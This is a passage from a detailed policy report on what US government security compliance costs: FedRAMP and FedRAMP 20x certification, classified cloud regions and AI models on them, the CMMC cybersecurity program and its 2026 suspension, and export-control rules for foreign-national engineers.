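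Sponsoring agencies also spend money. Most of their estimates ranged from $69,000 to $400,000 per service, and the Department of Veterans Affairs estimated an average of $380,000 across 27 services, or about $10 million in all. An agency that expects to use a product in only one office has little reason to pay that much, which helps explain why companies struggled to find sponsors.

GAO's figures don't separate low, moderate and high services, so they can't be used to work out what each step up costs. The cost of meeting the Pentagon's levels is even harder to estimate. A company aiming for Level 6 also needs a facility clearance and cleared engineers. At the earlier estimate of $57,000 for each engineer who is half-idle while waiting for a Secret clearance, a team of five would add about $285,000 before it had access to a classified server.

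MITRE found that contractors also pay their staff to prove twice that they meet the same security controls. Contractors said that different parts of the Pentagon want different evidence for those controls and often don't accept each other's assessments.

### FedRAMP's new rules

By mid-2024, FedRAMP had approved fewer than 350 services in ten years, and more than 75 were waiting for review, according to FedRAMP (2025). Authorizations took over a year on average. GSA moved staff onto the backlog, cleared it, and finished fiscal year 2025 with 144 authorizations, up from 49 the year before.

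GSA estimated at the time that an authorization took about five weeks, according to Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025). That figure appears to cover only the government's part of the process, which follows the months a company spends rebuilding its systems, hiring an assessor and fixing weaknesses, so the whole process probably takes much longer. FedRAMP (2025) likewise claims under 30 days only for the final review.

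The larger change is a new process called FedRAMP 20x, which replaces most of the written description with measurements of how the service actually behaves, gathered automatically where possible. Under rules that took effect in July 2026, FedRAMP issues "certifications" instead of authorizations, in four classes:

| Class | Replaces | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A | "FedRAMP Ready", a preliminary listing | Open since August 3 |
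| B | Low | Open since August 31 |
| C | Moderate | Open since August 31 |
| D | High | Pilot planned for late 2026, formal opening in early 2027 |

Class A should lower the cost of entry. A company can apply with a SOC 2 Type II report, a commercial audit that many software firms already buy for their business customers. Once it wins a federal customer, it has 12 months to begin moving to Class B or higher, according to FedRAMP (2026). That lets a startup put off most of the expense until a federal customer is paying for the product.

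But keeping a certification may get more demanding. Providers must file quarterly reports and give notice of some security incidents within 15 minutes, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). That deadline is hard to meet without someone on duty at night. Providers on the old process also face a second round of spending, because FedRAMP will stop accepting new applications under it after June 11, 2027, and guarantees existing certifications only until the end of 2028.

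AI companies have been among the first to be certified under FedRAMP 20x. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, received the first full Class C certification in the autumn of 2026, according to *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026). OpenAI's ChatGPT had a Class C pilot certification, and Google's Gemini for Government had a Class B pilot certification. Nearly 100 other products were in process, including one from Anthropic. FedRAMP has published no costs for the new process, so its savings are still only predicted.

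### Why a separate region costs more

A commercial cloud is cheap partly because thousands of customers share the same machines, staff and spare capacity. A classified region gives up much of that sharing:

- **Hardware.** The provider has to buy servers, storage and spares for the region alone, and can't lend idle machines to commercial customers.
- **Staff.** Everyone who runs the region needs a clearance, so the provider can't use its engineers in Dublin or Hyderabad for the night shift.
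- **Links.** Traffic between sites goes through government-approved encryption devices, and customers need a connection to the classified network.
- **Updates.** Engineers can't simply download a patch or a new model. They have to check it and bring it in through a controlled transfer system.

Customers can also wait a long time for the connection. MITRE wants a single portal for ordering access to the Secret network, with deadlines the Pentagon would have to meet. It also wants standard designs for the systems that move data between networks.

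Staffing costs less per AI accelerator, the specialized chip that trains and runs AI models, in a larger region. Keeping one post filled at all hours takes about five people. If a region needs ten such posts, and each of the 50 people costs the $210,000 a year assumed earlier for an engineer, staffing costs $10.5 million a year. Spread over every hour of the year, that adds about $1.20 per accelerator-hour in a region with 1,000 accelerators and six cents in one with 20,000. The real difference is smaller because a larger site would need more technicians, but it is still a good reason for agencies to share a few big regions.

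### What customers pay

Cloud providers publish prices for their unclassified government regions. In 2024, AWS charged about 20 to 25 percent more for ordinary servers in GovCloud, its US government region, than in Virginia, and about 70 percent more for basic storage. The markup varies by product, and large customers negotiate discounts in both places.

Part of the premium comes from required add-ons. Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization* requires customers at Levels 2, 4 and 5 to use Assured Workloads software and one of Google's two higher support plans. For a company that would otherwise use basic support, the difference in price is a compliance cost.

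The providers publish no prices for their Secret and Top Secret regions. The Pentagon buys much of its cloud service through a $9 billion contract with the four largest providers and is preparing a successor open to more companies, according to *Pentagon to solicit entrants for next giant cloud-service contract vehicle* (Wakeman, 2026). The $9 billion is a limit on spending over several years and many kinds of service, so outsiders cannot calculate an hourly price from it without knowing how many servers the money buys.

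The example below therefore covers an unclassified government region. A company rents 1,000 accelerators for a year at an assumed commercial price of $3 an hour each, and the government region charges 25 percent more. That is the markup on ordinary servers, and the markup on accelerators could be quite different.

| | Commercial region | Government region, equally busy | Government region, half as busy |
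|---|---|---|---|
| Price per accelerator-hour | $3.00 | $3.75 | $3.75 |
| Rent for the year | $26.3 million | $32.9 million | $32.9 million |
| Share of hours in use | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Cost per hour of use | $3.75 | $4.69 | $9.38 |

The markup adds $6.6 million a year, and idle time can easily cost more. A company with one government customer may have nothing to run on its government accelerators at night, and it can't move commercial work there without mixing systems it has promised to keep apart. If use falls from 80 to 40 percent, each useful hour costs two and a half times the commercial figure, including the markup.

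For a small company, FedRAMP approval would cost more than the computing or the markup. Eight accelerators would cost about $210,000 a year in the commercial region, and the markup would add $53,000. FedRAMP approval costs an average of $1.55 million according to GAO, or $310,000 a year when spread over five years.

### AI models on classified networks

Commercial language models began to reach classified networks in 2024. In May, Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 into an isolated cloud for the intelligence agencies. In November, Anthropic and the software company Palantir announced that Claude would run at Level 6 on AWS. OpenAI and Anthropic both relied on regions that a cloud provider had already built.

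In July 2025 the Pentagon signed prototype deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers, many of them heavily redacted, and reports that the prototypes became the basis of tools now on classified networks.

The Pentagon then had a dispute with Anthropic over contract terms the company wanted against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and turned to other suppliers. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that by May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies to put AI on networks at Levels 6 and 7: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle. Some were still settling the details of their contracts.

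OpenAI has published the most about how this works. Under the terms in its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI's models run only in the cloud, not on military equipment in the field. OpenAI operates its own safety software around the models and supplies cleared engineers to help the government. Cleared safety researchers are also involved. A developer on these terms therefore needs its own cleared staff, even if it owns no classified building.

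The Pentagon took months to switch models for its classified work. In September 2026, more than six months after the supply chain dispute broke out, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90 percent of that work had moved off Anthropic's models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said relying on a single model, whoever made it, had been a mistake. Keeping several models on a classified network would make the next switch easier, but the Pentagon would have to pay to test and update each one.

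The published sums give little indication of what any of this cost. The $200 million is a ceiling, and it pays for developing prototypes as well as running them. Poulson found in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that OpenAI's largest publicly recorded federal payout was $3.5 million. Officials gave no contract values when the Pentagon announced the 2026 agreements, according to WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026).

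The ceiling does limit the scale. OpenAI's deal runs for two years (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*), so it allows an average of $100 million a year. Spent entirely on accelerators at $3.75 an hour, that would rent about 3,000 of them year-round. This is enough to serve a model to many users but far too few to train a new frontier model, for which developers use clusters many times that size.

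### Scarce accelerators and late software

Providers don't disclose how many accelerators their Secret and Top Secret regions contain. If a region has none free, paying 25 percent more won't solve the problem, because the provider can't quickly bring in machines from a commercial data center. Cleared staff have to install the hardware in an accredited building.

In November 2025, Amazon announced the largest known expansion, an investment of up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for US government customers. It plans to start construction in 2026 and add nearly 1.3 gigawatts across its Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions. If each accelerator needs two kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, that could power about 650,000 accelerators. Amazon did not say how it would divide the capacity among these regions, and much of it may go to unclassified work.

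The plan comes to about $38 billion per gigawatt. Industry estimates in 2025 for commercial AI data centers, including the chips, ranged from roughly $35 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt. By that comparison, the added cost of building to government standards is too small to notice next to the cost of the chips. The evidence is weak because "up to $50 billion" is an announced figure, not a record of construction spending, but it fits the staffing example above, in which a large site spreads its security costs very thinly.

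MITRE wants the Pentagon to keep removing barriers to "Classified Infrastructure-as-a-Service", meaning classified computing that a company can rent instead of building. This would help small companies most, if the classified cloud regions have enough capacity for them.

A customer who gets the capacity may still get an older or more limited product. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for unclassified AI, added ChatGPT only in August 2026, after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems could be done in 20 minutes with Claude at home, and that the portal could not build agents or connect to an inbox.

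That is one person's impression, probably of a task that suits AI well. Even so, the lost three hours and 40 minutes would be worth about $370 at $100 an hour, while the markup in the example is 75 cents per accelerator-hour. Classified networks are harder to update than GenAI.mil, so their users may lose even more time.

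## CMMC and the dispute over its price

Most defense contractors never use a classified network, but many keep CUI, such as engineering drawings, on ordinary office computers. The cost of proving those computers are secure has become a political issue. The Small Business Administration (SBA), the federal agency that represents small firms, says the Pentagon's certification program, CMMC, can cost a small company almost $600,000. The Pentagon estimates about $102,000. The estimates differ mostly because the two agencies count different costs.

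### Rules without inspectors

A clause in defense contracts gave companies with controlled unclassified information (CUI) until December 31, 2017 to meet NIST SP 800-171, whose 110 requirements include staff training, two-factor login and threat monitoring. A company must also write a security plan explaining how it meets each requirement, use only cloud services that meet the FedRAMP Moderate standard or its equivalent, and hold subcontractors that handle CUI to the same duties. It must report a cyber incident to the Pentagon within 72 hours, according to *CMMC Updates* from NCMBC, a center that helps North Carolina firms win defense work.

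For years the Pentagon mostly took bidders at their word when they said they complied, as the Department of Defense (2024) acknowledges in the rule that set up the current version of CMMC. From late 2020 bidders also had to post a score out of 110 in a Pentagon database. A company that scored below 110 had to write a plan for closing the gaps, but the standard set no deadline for carrying it out.

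This arrangement rewarded companies that overstated their security. A firm that reported its gaps honestly had to spend money fixing them, while a rival could report a perfect score, spend nothing and bid lower. The Pentagon was unlikely to notice a false score. By the time it published the 2024 rule, its assessment center had examined 357 companies, including the major prime contractors, while more than 31,000 were winning contracts with the cybersecurity clause each year.

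The Pentagon's inspector general concluded in a 2019 report that contractors did not consistently implement the requirements. In 2022 the inspector general reviewed ten research contractors and found all ten in violation, according to CSIS. Ten is a small sample, and missing a single requirement counts as a violation. A firm with a 99 percent chance of meeting each of the 110 requirements would have only about a one-in-three chance of meeting them all. Still, ten violations out of ten would be unlikely if most companies claimed to comply and were right.

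### The three levels

The Pentagon announced CMMC in 2019 as a way to check compliance with existing rules. The first version had five levels and drew about 750 public comments, many of them about cost and complexity. In November 2021 the Pentagon cut it to three levels and let more companies assess themselves.

| Level | Information | Requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 basic ones | The company, every year |
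| 2, self-assessed | Less sensitive CUI | The 110 in NIST SP 800-171 | The company, every three years |
| 2, certified | Most defense-related CUI | The same 110 | An outside assessment firm, every three years |
| 3 | CUI for critical programs | The 110, plus 24 from NIST SP 800-172 | The Pentagon's assessment center, every three years |

At every level, the company must also affirm each year that it still complies. A company seeking Level 3 must first get a Level 2 certification from an outside assessor.

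A company that scores at least 80 percent on a Level 2 assessment can get conditional status if the rule allows it to postpone every requirement it missed. It then has 180 days to meet those requirements and pass a second assessment.

The Pentagon planned four phases, a year apart. Phase I began on November 10, 2025, with self-assessments. Phase II would have brought in outside assessors in November 2026, Phase III would have added Level 3 in November 2027, and Phase IV would have extended the program to all covered contracts in November 2028.

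### How the Pentagon reached $102,000

Critics of the first version had complained that the Pentagon's cost estimates were too low. For the 2024 rule, officials allowed more time for preparation and added the cost of consultants and outsourced IT. These are the resulting figures for each company:

| | Small company | Larger company |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 self-assessment, each year | $5,977 | $4,042 |
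| Level 2 self-assessment, over three years | $37,196 | $48,827 |
| Level 2 outside assessment, over three years | $104,670 | $117,768 |
| Level 3 government assessment, over three years | $12,802 | $44,445 |
| Level 3 engineering, one-time | $2.7 million | $21.1 million |
| Level 3 engineering, each year | $490,000 | $4.12 million |

The estimated cost of Level 1 is higher for a small company because the Pentagon assumed the company would hire an outside IT provider at $260 an hour, whereas a larger company would use its own specialist at $97.

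The three-year figures for Level 2 include two later affirmations. Without them, an outside assessment costs a small company $101,752. The rule lists the hours by phase of work, and adding them up by person shows how much of the cost goes to each person.

| Who does the work | Hours | Hourly rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company director | 126 | $190.52 | $24,006 |
| Outside IT provider | 176 | $260.28 | $45,809 |
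| In-house IT specialist | 8 | $86.24 | $704 |
| Assessment firm | 120 | $260.28 | $31,234 |
| **Total, allowing for rounding** | **430** | | **$101,752** |

The assessment firm gets less than a third of the money. The largest share goes to the IT provider that helps the company gather evidence and answer the assessors' questions.

Several of the assumptions look optimistic. The 120 hours cover three assessors for one week, and if they needed two weeks, the total would rise to about $133,000. The Pentagon also assumed that every company passes on its first attempt, and it left out the second Level 2 assessment that a company with conditional status needs. It added only 30 percent to wages for benefits and some office costs. If it had doubled wages instead, as in its NISPOM estimate, the director's time would cost about $37,000, not $24,000.

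Outside certification costs a small company about $35,000 a year, or $1,740 per employee at a 20-person machine shop. A company with 500 employees would pay about $79 per employee.

### What the whole program would cost industry

In the 2024 rule, the Pentagon works through the second year of the rollout in detail. Combining its figures for small and larger companies gives:

| Type of assessment | Companies assessed that year | Cost to industry |
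|---|---|---|
| Level 2, self-assessed | 136 | $5.0 million |
| Level 2, certified | 2,599 | $272.5 million |
| Level 3 | 50 | $275.9 million |
| **Total** | **2,785** | **$553.4 million** |

Level 1 adds little. The Pentagon put it at $5.2 million for 945 companies in the first year.

Costs would then rise steeply. The Pentagon expected outside assessments of larger companies to increase from 673 in the second year to 4,452 in the fourth. If assessments of small companies increased in proportion, there would be about 17,200 new certifications in the fourth year, at a cost of $1.8 billion. That is more than the official estimate of what industry spent on protecting classified information in 2017.

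The Pentagon's cost estimate for the 50 Level 3 companies is as high as its estimate for the 2,599 at Level 2 because the two estimates count different things. Level 3 requirements are new, so the estimate includes the hardware, software and labor to meet them. Companies should already have met the Level 1 and 2 requirements, so the estimates for those levels cover only checking compliance. If the Pentagon had counted only assessment costs at Level 3, the most demanding level would appear to cost a small company $12,802, about an eighth of the price of Level 2.

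### The price of resisting a state

The Level 3 figures are also an official estimate of the cost of defending against advanced persistent threats, which are attackers with great expertise and resources who keep trying different methods. Many of them work for governments. The Pentagon took Level 3's 24 extra requirements from a list of 35 that NIST wrote for defending against them.

A larger company would spend $21.1 million on installation, or about $880,000 per requirement, and then $4.12 million a year, for a total of $33.5 million over three years. The assessments, including the prerequisite Level 2 certification, add only about $160,000.

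These figures are less transparent than the ones for Level 2 because the Pentagon's cost summary gives the engineering costs as lump sums, without the hours and rates behind them. "Larger company" also covers everything from a mid-sized electronics firm to an aircraft manufacturer, so a company's real costs could be many times higher or lower than the estimate. The assessment figure for small companies is hard to believe. The Pentagon assumes that a director needs ten hours to prepare and eight hours to take part, with no help from the IT provider, but 118 hours for the same tasks in the easier Level 2 assessment.

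Spending this money would not guarantee safety. The Pentagon expects the extra requirements to reduce the risk from advanced attackers but doesn't estimate by how much.

### Where the SBA's $593,800 might come from

In a news release praising the suspension of Phase II, the SBA (2026) estimated that total costs "can reach approximately $593,800 per CMMC certification" for a small firm that needs an outside assessment, and about $388,600 for one that can assess itself. The SBA doesn't explain its method in the release or say how common such costs are.

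Subtracting the Pentagon's three-year assessment costs from the SBA's totals shows how much is left for controls, meaning the security measures themselves.

| Small company | Outside assessment | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment firm | $31,234 | none |
| Preparation, participation and affirmations | $73,436 | $37,196 |
| Left over for controls and anything else | $489,130 | $351,404 |
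| **SBA total** | **$593,800** | **$388,600** |

If this is how the SBA's totals break down, controls account for more than four-fifths of the $593,800. But the amount left for controls should be the same in both columns, because both companies must meet the same 110 requirements. It differs by about $138,000, so the SBA must have assumed something else.

It may have used higher prices for assessors and consultants, or it may have expected companies to install more security when an outsider is going to check. The second explanation is plausible but would be an awkward argument for self-assessment.

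A third possibility is that the totals cover about nine years. Three rounds of assessment at the Pentagon's prices would leave $279,790 for controls in the first column and $277,012 in the second, a difference of only 1 percent. Another SBA figure also supports a period of about that length. DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2* reports that the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, cited SBA data suggesting that CMMC's later phases could cost small and medium-sized businesses more than $7 billion a year. The SBA says Phase II would have affected more than 120,000 small businesses. If each spent $593,800 over ten years, the total would be $7.1 billion a year, compared with almost $24 billion a year if each spent it over three.

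This is only an inference from a few published numbers, and the phrase "per CMMC certification" counts against it, since a certification lasts three years. If it is right, the SBA's estimate is about $60,000 to $66,000 a year for a small firm, which is much less alarming than $593,800. If the money covers only three years, $593,800 must be a worst case, because otherwise the $7 billion total would be far too low.

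### Which costs belong to CMMC

The cost Phase II would have added depends on where each company started, so neither agency's number fits every company. By the Pentagon's figures, an outside assessment costs about $67,000 more than a self-assessment over three years.

| Small company | Added cost |
|---|---|
| Already meets all 110 requirements | About $67,000 |
| Holds CUI but has not met the requirements | About $67,000, plus controls it has owed since 2017 |
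| New to defense work and about to receive CUI | The cost of certification, plus controls that the contract would require even without CMMC |
| Holds no CUI, but its prime contractor demands Level 2 | The cost of certification and all the controls |

The Pentagon's accounting is sound for the first company and legally sound for the second, though the second company's owner will still have to find the money. That company may have underbid honest competitors for years, so its sudden expense is a poor argument against checking compliance.

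New entrants have a better complaint, because they have to pay for the controls before they win any contracts, while an established contractor has already spread the cost over years of work. Established firms can also often recover part of the cost through their prices, as a Pentagon official predicted in Federal News Network's *DoD shepherds CMMC through Trump deregulatory initiative* (2025).

The Pentagon's reason for leaving controls out of its cost estimate doesn't apply to a company with no CUI, because no earlier rule required that company to have them. CSIS reports that prime contractors and government solicitations have increasingly demanded Level 2 from small subcontractors that don't currently need CUI. A prime may not know whether it will have to share CUI later, and requiring Level 2 from every supplier protects it at the suppliers' expense. The true cost of CMMC depends heavily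 on how many companies are in this position, and neither agency's estimate includes that number.

The SBA's figures also weaken its case for the suspension. Pausing outside assessments leaves the controls and self-assessments in force, so a small firm that assesses itself still faces $388,600 in costs by the SBA's estimate, about two-thirds of the full $593,800. At the Pentagon's assessment prices, the pause saves only 11 percent of that total.

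A company can often save more by limiting where CUI goes. The rules let it confine the information to an enclave, a separate part of its network, and have only that part assessed. Suppose protecting each user costs $3,000 a year in licenses, monitoring and support. A 100-person company that covered everyone would pay $300,000 a year. If only ten people handled CUI and the company kept it in an enclave, it would pay $30,000 a year, plus the cost of setting up the enclave.

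To do this, the company has to know which information is CUI. According to Harper, contractors told the Pentagon that its offices mark CUI inconsistently, and they asked for mandatory marking and standard guidance on common types of data. A supplier that receives a folder of unmarked drawings may have to protect all of them or guess which ones are CUI.

### Were there enough assessors?

Even companies willing to pay might have struggled to find an assessor in time. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (March 2026) found that the Pentagon had addressed six of the seven elements of a sound strategy for CMMC, but not external risks. Officials acknowledged that they had not worked out what to do if private firms couldn't carry out enough assessments. They said leaders could issue waivers, but GAO warned that frequent waivers could defeat the program's purpose. The Pentagon agreed to document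 the risks and plan for them.

In July, Davies said that more than 100,000 companies needed outside assessments but there were only around 100 approved assessors, and that "the math just simply doesn't math" for small and medium-sized businesses. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) makes a similar comparison, citing experts who called for thousands of assessors instead of about 100.

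The figure of 100 seems to refer to firms. According to CSIS, there were 92 approved assessment firms and 633 certified assessors in late 2025. The table uses the Pentagon's estimate of 120 assessor hours for a small company and 200 for a larger one to calculate how many assessors the program needed. It assumes that each assessor spends 1,500 hours a year on assessments.

| Demand | Full-time assessors needed |
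|---|---|
| Second year of the Pentagon's plan | 244 |
| Third year | 816 |
| Fourth year | 1,613 |
| 100,000 small companies, each assessed once every three years | 2,667 |

On the Pentagon's schedule, 633 assessors could have handled the second year's assessments, and the shortage would have begun in the third year. Assessing 100,000 companies would take about four times as many people as were available. That is a serious problem, but far smaller than it appears from a ratio of 1,000 companies to one assessor, and the supply of assessors could have grown.

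The calculation may still be too optimistic. Some certified assessors probably work part-time or do consulting instead, and some Pentagon program offices were already asking for outside assessments before Phase II began. Companies would also have rushed to finish before the deadline, lengthening the wait and raising fees.

### The July suspension

On July 13, 2026, Davies and the Pentagon's acquisition chief, Michael Duffey, suspended Phase II and everything planned after it. In a memo, Davies called the program "structurally incompatible" with the need to expand the defense industry quickly (Ramish and Prince, 2026, *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*). Duffey said the pause would keep companies in the market that CMMC would otherwise have forced out.

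The Pentagon told contracting officers to remove outside and Level 3 assessments from open solicitations as soon as practicable. The officers must amend existing contracts before exercising the next option or during the next routine modification, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026).

McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026) stresses that companies must still meet the 110 requirements, post their scores, affirm their compliance and report incidents. The DoD CIO's office says it will enforce the standard through self-assessments and selected government assessments. At the pace of its earlier checks, the government would assess few companies.

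Many contractors seem to be continuing with CMMC despite the pause. Most respondents to an October survey by Redspin, which sells CMMC services, already had Level 2 certification or were still working toward it, and cybersecurity spending was largely unchanged, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. Companies that answer a CMMC firm's survey are probably more committed to certification than most. The pause also takes away a competitive advantage from contractors that have already paid for certification, because rivals can now bid for the same work with a self-assessment. Davies told those contractors that their money was not "spent in vain."

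### The cost of a false score

Without outside assessors, a company that exaggerates its score mainly risks a case under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from contractors that knowingly deceive it to get paid. The defense company MORSE Corp settled a case for $4.6 million and Georgia Tech Research Corporation settled one for $875,000, according to *Update on the CMMC Pause*, a post by the cybersecurity vendor Hive Systems. A company can be liable for a false statement even if nobody breaks into its systems.

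Whether this deters cheating depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose a small company could save $489,000 by skipping the controls, the most that the SBA's total seems to imply. If the penalty were as large as MORSE Corp's $4.6 million, cheating would stop being profitable on average once the chance of getting caught reached about 11 percent. If the penalty were the size of Georgia Tech's, the chance would have to reach 56 percent. These figures leave out legal fees and lost contracts, which would make cheating less attractive. But they also assume that a small company could pay $4.6 million, and many would go bankrupt first.

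Ramish and Prince argue that the pause may increase companies' exposure to such cases. An outside assessor can find an honest mistake before the company relies on it to win a contract. A company that assesses itself signs a statement to the government that no outsider has checked, so a whistleblower or investigator may be the first to notice an error. Ramish and Prince are lawyers for contractors and stand to benefit from the warning, but the reasoning holds for any company that isn't sure how to interpret the requirements.

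### The case for outside checks

CMMC's defenders think the Pentagon's pause was a mistake. Arrington (2026), a former Pentagon chief information officer, argues in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* that the program works but needs refining, and that this is a bad time to loosen the standard. George Mason University's *CMMC Phase 2 Delay* (2026) argues that self-assessments can't give the government as much confidence as independent assessments.

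The record since 2017 supports them. The Pentagon has already tried requiring the controls and trusting companies to report their own compliance, and its inspector general found that this didn't work. The suspension brings back much the same system, except that companies must now make more formal statements about their compliance.

From January 2020 to February 2022, US agencies observed Russian state-sponsored hackers regularly targeting cleared contractors. The hackers obtained sensitive unclassified information, which the Pentagon says offers insight into when the United States will deploy its weapons. A drawing of a missile part is equally useful to them whether they steal it from a small supplier or a prime contractor.

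It is much harder to show how much theft CMMC would prevent, and the Pentagon's 2024 rule gives no forecast. The rule cites a 2010 estimate that hackers steal $300 billion of American intellectual property a year. Preventing 0.2 percent of that theft would cover the $553 million cost of the program's second year. But the estimate is 16 years old and covers the whole economy, not just defense contractors.

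Davies's main objection to CMMC is that it measures compliance at one moment, while attackers keep changing their methods. She also objects that it protects data but not the machines on a factory floor. Both criticisms are fair, and the second may matter more for a company that makes parts. But a self-assessment every three years also measures compliance at one moment, and it covers the same data. Continuous monitoring might be better than either, if the Pentagon can find a version that small companies can afford and outsiders can verify.

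### What contractors told the task force

When it suspended Phase II, the Pentagon set up a 60-day task force and asked industry for comments. Its seven questions, reproduced by the SBA Office of Advocacy, include which controls reduce risk most and which cost a lot for little benefit. Good answers would be more useful than another estimate of total cost, because they could show which of the 110 requirements to keep. The question about cost was less well designed. Companies were asked to name their five biggest burdens under CMMC and NIST SP 800-171 together, which makes it harder to separate the burden of one from the other, the distinction at the center of the dispute.

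More than 1,100 responses had arrived by the August deadline, filling over 10,000 pages. Davies said in September that more than half supported the pause and some reform. She also said that assessment firms had asked how the Pentagon would now prove that contractors follow the rules. Universities asked for more flexible requirements and better access to the Pentagon's compliance experts, according to *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (Cummings, 2026).

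On October 26, Federal News Network reported on internal Pentagon summaries of 997 responses. According to Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, respondents often complained about software licenses, specialized systems, documentation and uncertainty over which information they had to protect. Some also objected to the cost of outside assessments, the part of CMMC that the Pentagon had suspended.

This suggests that much of the burden comes from the controls and from confusion about where they apply. Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* likewise attributes the suspension partly to companies' difficulty meeting standards already in force. But the responses can't show what a typical contractor thinks, because only 509 of the 997 came from the defense industry and companies with strong opinions were more likely to write in.

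A day later, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps. Hive Systems lists the main options, which would reduce different parts of the bill:

- **Better marking of CUI and clearer limits on which systems count.** This would reduce spending on controls, probably the largest part, and would help companies that now protect far more than they need to.
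- **Credit for work done under other cybersecurity frameworks.** This would mainly save preparation time, which the Pentagon values at more than twice the assessor's fee for a small company.
- **More consistent guidance for assessors.** Companies would waste less time preparing evidence that their assessor doesn't want.
- **More flexible deadlines for fixing certain gaps.** Companies could spread out their spending, but the gaps would stay open longer.
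- **A narrower Phase II.** Fewer companies would pay for outside assessments, and the existing assessors might be able to handle them.

The task force also discussed moving to the third revision of NIST SP 800-171. That could raise costs at first, since companies would have to update their plans and some of their systems.

CSIS suggests ten-year SBA loans for one-time compliance costs. Borrowing the full $593,800 at 7 percent would mean payments of about $85,000 a year. A loan would let a new company spread the expense over the years in which it earns money from defense work, though it wouldn't make compliance cheaper. CSIS also proposes forgiving loans for companies that meet performance targets, which would shift part of the cost to taxpayers. Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon already offer grants that can cover CMMC expenses.

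The task force's report was due in mid-September. Davies gave no new date that month, but said the review would not take six to twelve months, according to Secureframe (2026), a compliance software vendor. At the end of October the options were still only recommendations. Phase II was supposed to begin on November 10, but that date passed, apparently without a decision, and in early December contractors still have no restart date. Davies and Duffey have not ruled out canceling the program. A company that pays for an outside assessment now risks spending about $67,000 more than a self-assessment would cost, for a certificate the Pentagon may never require. Spending on the controls is much less risky, because the company's contracts require them whatever happens to CMMC.

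## Export controls and foreign-national staff

CMMC is meant to keep outsiders away from a company's drawings, while export controls also limit which of its own employees may see them. If a US firm shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer, even in a US office, the law treats that as an export to the engineer's country. The firm may need a federal license before making this "deemed export." These rules already apply to AI developers, whether or not they have a government contract.

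### Two sets of rules

The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover most other items, including civilian products with military uses.

| | ITAR | EAR |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Items on the US Munitions List, such as missiles, warships and their specialized parts | Items with civilian and military uses, less sensitive military parts, and most ordinary goods |
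| Controlled information | "Technical data" needed to design, make, operate, repair or modify a military item | "Technology" needed to develop, produce or use a listed item |
| Who needs approval | Nearly every foreign employee | Depends on the technology and the employee's country |
| Which nationality counts | Every citizenship the person holds or has held, and any current permanent residency | The most recent citizenship or permanent residency |
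| Registration | Required, with a yearly fee | None |

The company can release technology by emailing a file, explaining a process aloud or letting someone inspect a machine closely. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that seeing an item briefly, or having potential access to technology, may not count as a release. Both regimes also exclude published information and general principles taught at universities.

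A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident, a refugee or someone granted asylum. An engineer on an H-1B work visa is therefore a foreign person, and so is someone still waiting for an asylum decision. A permanent resident can open the same export-controlled files as a citizen, but only citizens can normally get a security clearance.

### One engineer, step by step

Suppose a company makes civilian thermal-imaging cameras and wants an Indian citizen on an H-1B visa to help design the sensor.

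1. **Classify the technology.** The company checks the design data against the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code and a list of reasons for control. If the data belongs on the Munitions List instead, ITAR applies. A mistake here makes every later step wrong.
2. **Check the employee's nationality.** Design data for advanced thermal cameras generally requires a license for every country except Canada, so an Indian engineer needs one. An engineer who was born in India and later became a Canadian citizen does not. Under ITAR both countries would count.
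3. **Apply for a license.** The company describes the technology, the job, and the engineer's background and immigration status. BIS can consult the Defense, State and Energy Departments, and may attach conditions to an approval.
4. **Write a technology control plan.** Companies with foreign owners write a similar plan for DCSA. This one names the files, rooms and meetings that the engineer can't enter, and the person who enforces the limits.
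5. **Separate the engineer until approval arrives.** The company blocks the files, moves test equipment out of sight and gives the engineer other work. Systems administrators are easy to overlook, because they can often open everything on a server.
6. **Keep records.** The company has to keep the license, the plan and related papers for five years. Access logs help it prove that nobody opened a file early.

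An employer has to take the first two steps before an H-1B worker starts the job, because it must certify on the visa petition whether the worker will need an export license.

### Fees, hours and waiting times

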